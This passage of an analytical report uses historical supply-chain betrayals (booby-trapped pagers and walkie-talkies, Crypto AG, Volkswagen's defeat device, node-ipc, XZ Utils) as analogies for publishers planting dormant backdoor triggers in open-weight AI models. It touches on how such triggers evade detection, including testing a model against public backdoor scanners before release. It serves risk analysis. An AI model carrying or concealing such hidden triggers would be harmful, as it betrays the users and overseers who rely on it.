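On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by members of the armed group Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon and Syria, killing at least 12 people, including two children, and injuring about 2,800. Israeli intelligence had hidden explosives in the pagers and set them off with a message. The pagers carried the brand of Gold Apollo, an established Taiwanese company, which said a Hungarian firm, BAC Consulting, had made them under licence.

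The New York Times reported that BAC was an Israeli front, and that it also supplied ordinary pagers to ordinary clients. The company was founded only in 2022 and had no future business to protect, so the threat of lost sales couldn't deter it. It didn't need a long record of its own because it licensed the brand of Gold Apollo, which had decades of normal business behind it. A buyer who checked BAC itself would have found almost nothing. Users of adapted models can face a similar problem.

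According to Reuters, Hezbollah tested some of the pagers by putting them through airport scanners, which raised no alarm. The bombs' designers presumably expected such checks and could test their pagers beforehand, just as a publisher can check a model with publicly available backdoor scanners before releasing it.

The walkie-talkies that exploded in Lebanon on 18 September 2024 are the closest known parallel to a dormant trigger. The Washington Post reported that Israeli intelligence began getting them into the country in 2015 and for nine years used them only to eavesdrop, while keeping the option of detonating them in a crisis. Anyone who took those nine years without an explosion as evidence that the devices were safe would have been wrong. The operation also shows that an attacker can wait that long.

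American officials told the news site Axios that Israel detonated the pagers when it did because it feared that Hezbollah was about to discover the explosives in them. This timing broadly fits Axelrod and Iliev's model, in which an attacker has less reason to wait if the means of attack may soon stop working.

### Long records and slow discoveries

The five cases differ greatly in how long the hidden behaviour lasted before the public had firm confirmation of it:

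| Case | Good record beforehand | Time until confirmation | Disloyal from the start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto AG | Over 20 years, counting the wartime machines | 53 years | No |
| Volkswagen | Decades of selling cars | About 7 years | No |
| node-ipc (2022) | About 8 years | Days | No |
| XZ Utils | Over 2 years of contributions | About 5 weeks | Yes, in Jia Tan's case |
| Pagers | About 2 years, under a borrowed brand | Months, when they exploded | Yes |

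Crypto AG, Volkswagen and the maintainer of node-ipc had largely earned their reputations before they betrayed their users' trust. Their early records were accurate but stopped being a good guide to their behaviour. Jia Tan and BAC built or borrowed a reputation in order to exploit it, as some operators of drug markets probably did before their exit scams. A customer looking only at the record would have had trouble telling the two groups apart.

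Outsiders found the hidden code in node-ipc and XZ Utils within weeks, partly because they could read it or take it apart. They took years to confirm the hidden behaviour in Volkswagen's engines, and decades to confirm it in Crypto AG's machines. Open weights are as easy to obtain as open-source code, but nobody can yet read them in the same way, so the slower cases are probably the better guide to models. The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the table can't include backdoors in open-source code that nobody has found, even if they have been there for twenty years.

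### How often the supplier is the attacker

Five dramatic cases can't show how often trusted suppliers betray their customers. *Breaking Trust* (2020), by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, is more systematic. It covers 115 attacks and serious vulnerabilities in software supply chains over about a decade, and links at least 27 of the attacks to states. Its main findings concern methods, such as hijacking updates, abusing the certificates that vouch for software, and putting malicious apps in app stores. They don't include a count of how often established suppliers attacked their own customers.

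In the best-known attacks of this kind, the supplier was also a victim. Intruders broke into the software company SolarWinds and the makers of the cleaning tool CCleaner, then used those companies' updates to reach customers. With malicious apps, the attacker is often the original supplier, but many of those apps never had a good record, so a useful base rate for publishers would have to exclude them.

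CNCF's *npm Library ‘node-ipc’ Sabotaged with npm Library ‘peacenotwar’ in Protest*, an entry in an open-source software foundation's catalogue, classes the 2022 sabotage as the work of a malicious maintainer. But the foundation's definition of that class also includes intruders who take over a maintainer's account, so a count of the entries in that class would combine sabotage by maintainers with sabotage by intruders.

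Even a perfect count of known cases would probably understate the share of attacks by original suppliers. When an intruder breaks in, the supplier has reason to investigate and customers have reason to demand answers. A supplier that planted the code itself has every reason to obstruct them. Suppose that original suppliers carry out 10% of all attacks, and that the public learns of 80% of the intrusions but only 20% of the suppliers' own attacks. The suppliers' share of the known cases would then be:

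0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 2.7%

Some cases are missing from the table. Former intelligence officials told Miller that the CIA secretly bought a second encryption company and propped up a third, but neither the CIA history nor the German one gives details about either company. The known cases also came to light partly through luck, and the table might have been shorter without a leaked history, a university's road tests or an engineer's curiosity about a half-second delay.

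Case histories make betrayal look common because nobody writes one about a cipher company that sold sound machines for fifty years. Suppose that 100,000 suppliers have long, clean records, that 20 of them betray their customers in a given year, and that outsiders catch five. All five would have had long, clean records, but a customer who picked one of the 100,000 at random would have had only a 1 in 5,000 chance of picking a supplier that betrayed its customers that year.

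An analyst therefore can't use these cases to estimate the prior probability that a publisher has planted a trigger. But they show that established companies, volunteers and states have all hidden conditional behaviour in products that people trusted, so a prior of zero would be unreasonable. A popular publisher may also deserve a higher prior than a random supplier, because access to its users would be more useful to an intelligence agency.

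### What exposure cost

The argument that an established publisher has too much to lose holds only if customers leave when they learn of a betrayal. Crypto AG is a good test because its customers were its victims. After the reports of the 1990s, at least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Saudi Arabia, once its biggest customer. Iran, whose arrest of a Crypto AG salesman had led to the reports, started buying again almost immediately.

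Many customers may have doubted the reports, which the company's chief executive denied on television, and some governments never got round to replacing their machines. Accusations against a publisher would often be just as hard to prove, which weakens deterrence. If the publisher in the earlier example lost only a tenth of its business when exposed, the threat of exposure would deter it from pursuing gains of up to $54 million, down from $540 million.

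Crypto AG's sales eventually collapsed, partly because encryption moved from machines to software. By the mid-1990s the company would have closed without American money. The CIA kept it going because the agency valued the intercepted messages more than the profits. A state could also fund a model publisher that had lost its customers.

The CIA had left by the time the full story came out in 2020. Former officials estimate that the 2018 sale of the company's assets brought in $50 million to $70 million. The new owners then bore much of the damage from the exposure. The Swiss government had suspended the successor companies' general export licences shortly before the story appeared, and in June 2020 it indefinitely postponed decisions on their individual applications. The oversight committee considered the suspension unjustified.

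The maintainer of node-ipc also kept most of the package's users. Socket's *node-ipc*, a page on a software security site, shows about 679,000 weekly downloads in 2026, 36% fewer than in March 2022, and still includes an invitation to sponsor the same maintainer. The sabotage may not explain all of that decline. Many downloads are automated, so the figure doesn't show that most developers forgave the maintainer or even knew about the sabotage. Jia Tan lost only a false name, and BAC had served its purpose.

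Volkswagen paid by far the most. It agreed to $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion in civil ones, on top of earlier settlements of $17.5 billion with owners, dealers and others, according to DW's *Volkswagen admits guilt in US criminal charges*. The total of $21.8 billion is about $37,000 for each of the 590,000 American cars, more than many of them cost new. Volkswagen lost money in 2015 for the first time in more than twenty years.

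Volkswagen kept most of its customers. The group sold about 10.1 million vehicles worldwide in 2014, 9.9 million in 2015 and 10.3 million in 2016, when it overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. The extra pollution harmed the public more than the drivers, so drivers had less reason to leave Volkswagen than a bank would have to drop a model that leaked its data. The punishment came mainly from courts and regulators, who could impose it because Volkswagen wanted to keep its large business in the United States. A publisher that gives its weights away and earns little in its victims' countries would be much harder to fine.
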